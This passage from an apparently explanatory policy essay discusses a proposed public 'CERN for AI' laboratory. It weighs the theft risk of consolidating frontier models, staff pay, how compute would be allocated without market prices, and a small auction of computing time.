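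Merging the companies' work into a single laboratory would put everything thieves want in one place. Today, though, a thief who wants a frontier model can choose the worst-protected company. If five companies each had an independent 10% risk of losing a model in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 41%. A single laboratory with a 20% risk would be robbed less often, but it would lose everyone's best methods at once. Merging therefore helps only if security is much better, which is why Brundage wants to build the secure data centres first.

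### Staff and customers

Public pay is an obstacle, though more for political reasons than financial ones. *CERN for AI* budgets an average of €500,000 a year per staff member, which is more than the typical company research scientist earns in the American figures cited earlier, but less than the millions of dollars in shares that frontier companies offer their best people. Staff make up only a seventh of the project's budget, so doubling every salary would raise the total from €31.5 billion to €36 billion. Governments that can afford the chips could also afford these salaries, but they may not want to justify to voters paying public employees a million euros a year.

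Some researchers would accept lower pay in exchange for access to bigger computers, which helped draw academics to companies. The laboratory would have to keep buying chips to retain these researchers.

A laboratory without customers would also lose the information that sales provide. When a hospital pays for one AI tool and cancels another, the developers learn which one it finds useful, and the price shows roughly how useful. Without prices, a committee has to decide whether a million hours of computing should go to drug design, translation or safety research, and it may favour the fields its members come from.

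Prices are a poor guide to the value of some things a public laboratory would exist to provide. Nobody pays much for research that makes a rival's model safer, or for protection against a disaster that would mostly hurt other people. *CERN for AI* also argues that companies tend to copy one another's methods because untried approaches are risky. It proposes that managers divide the computers among three to ten research programmes so that a few unpopular ideas get a proper trial.

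A public laboratory could recover some of the lost information without entering the race to sell the best model. It could auction part of its computing time and see which uses people would pay for. It could also let hospitals and schools use its older models if they report faults. The auction would have to stay small, because managers who depended on the income would have a reason to give paying users whatever they asked for.
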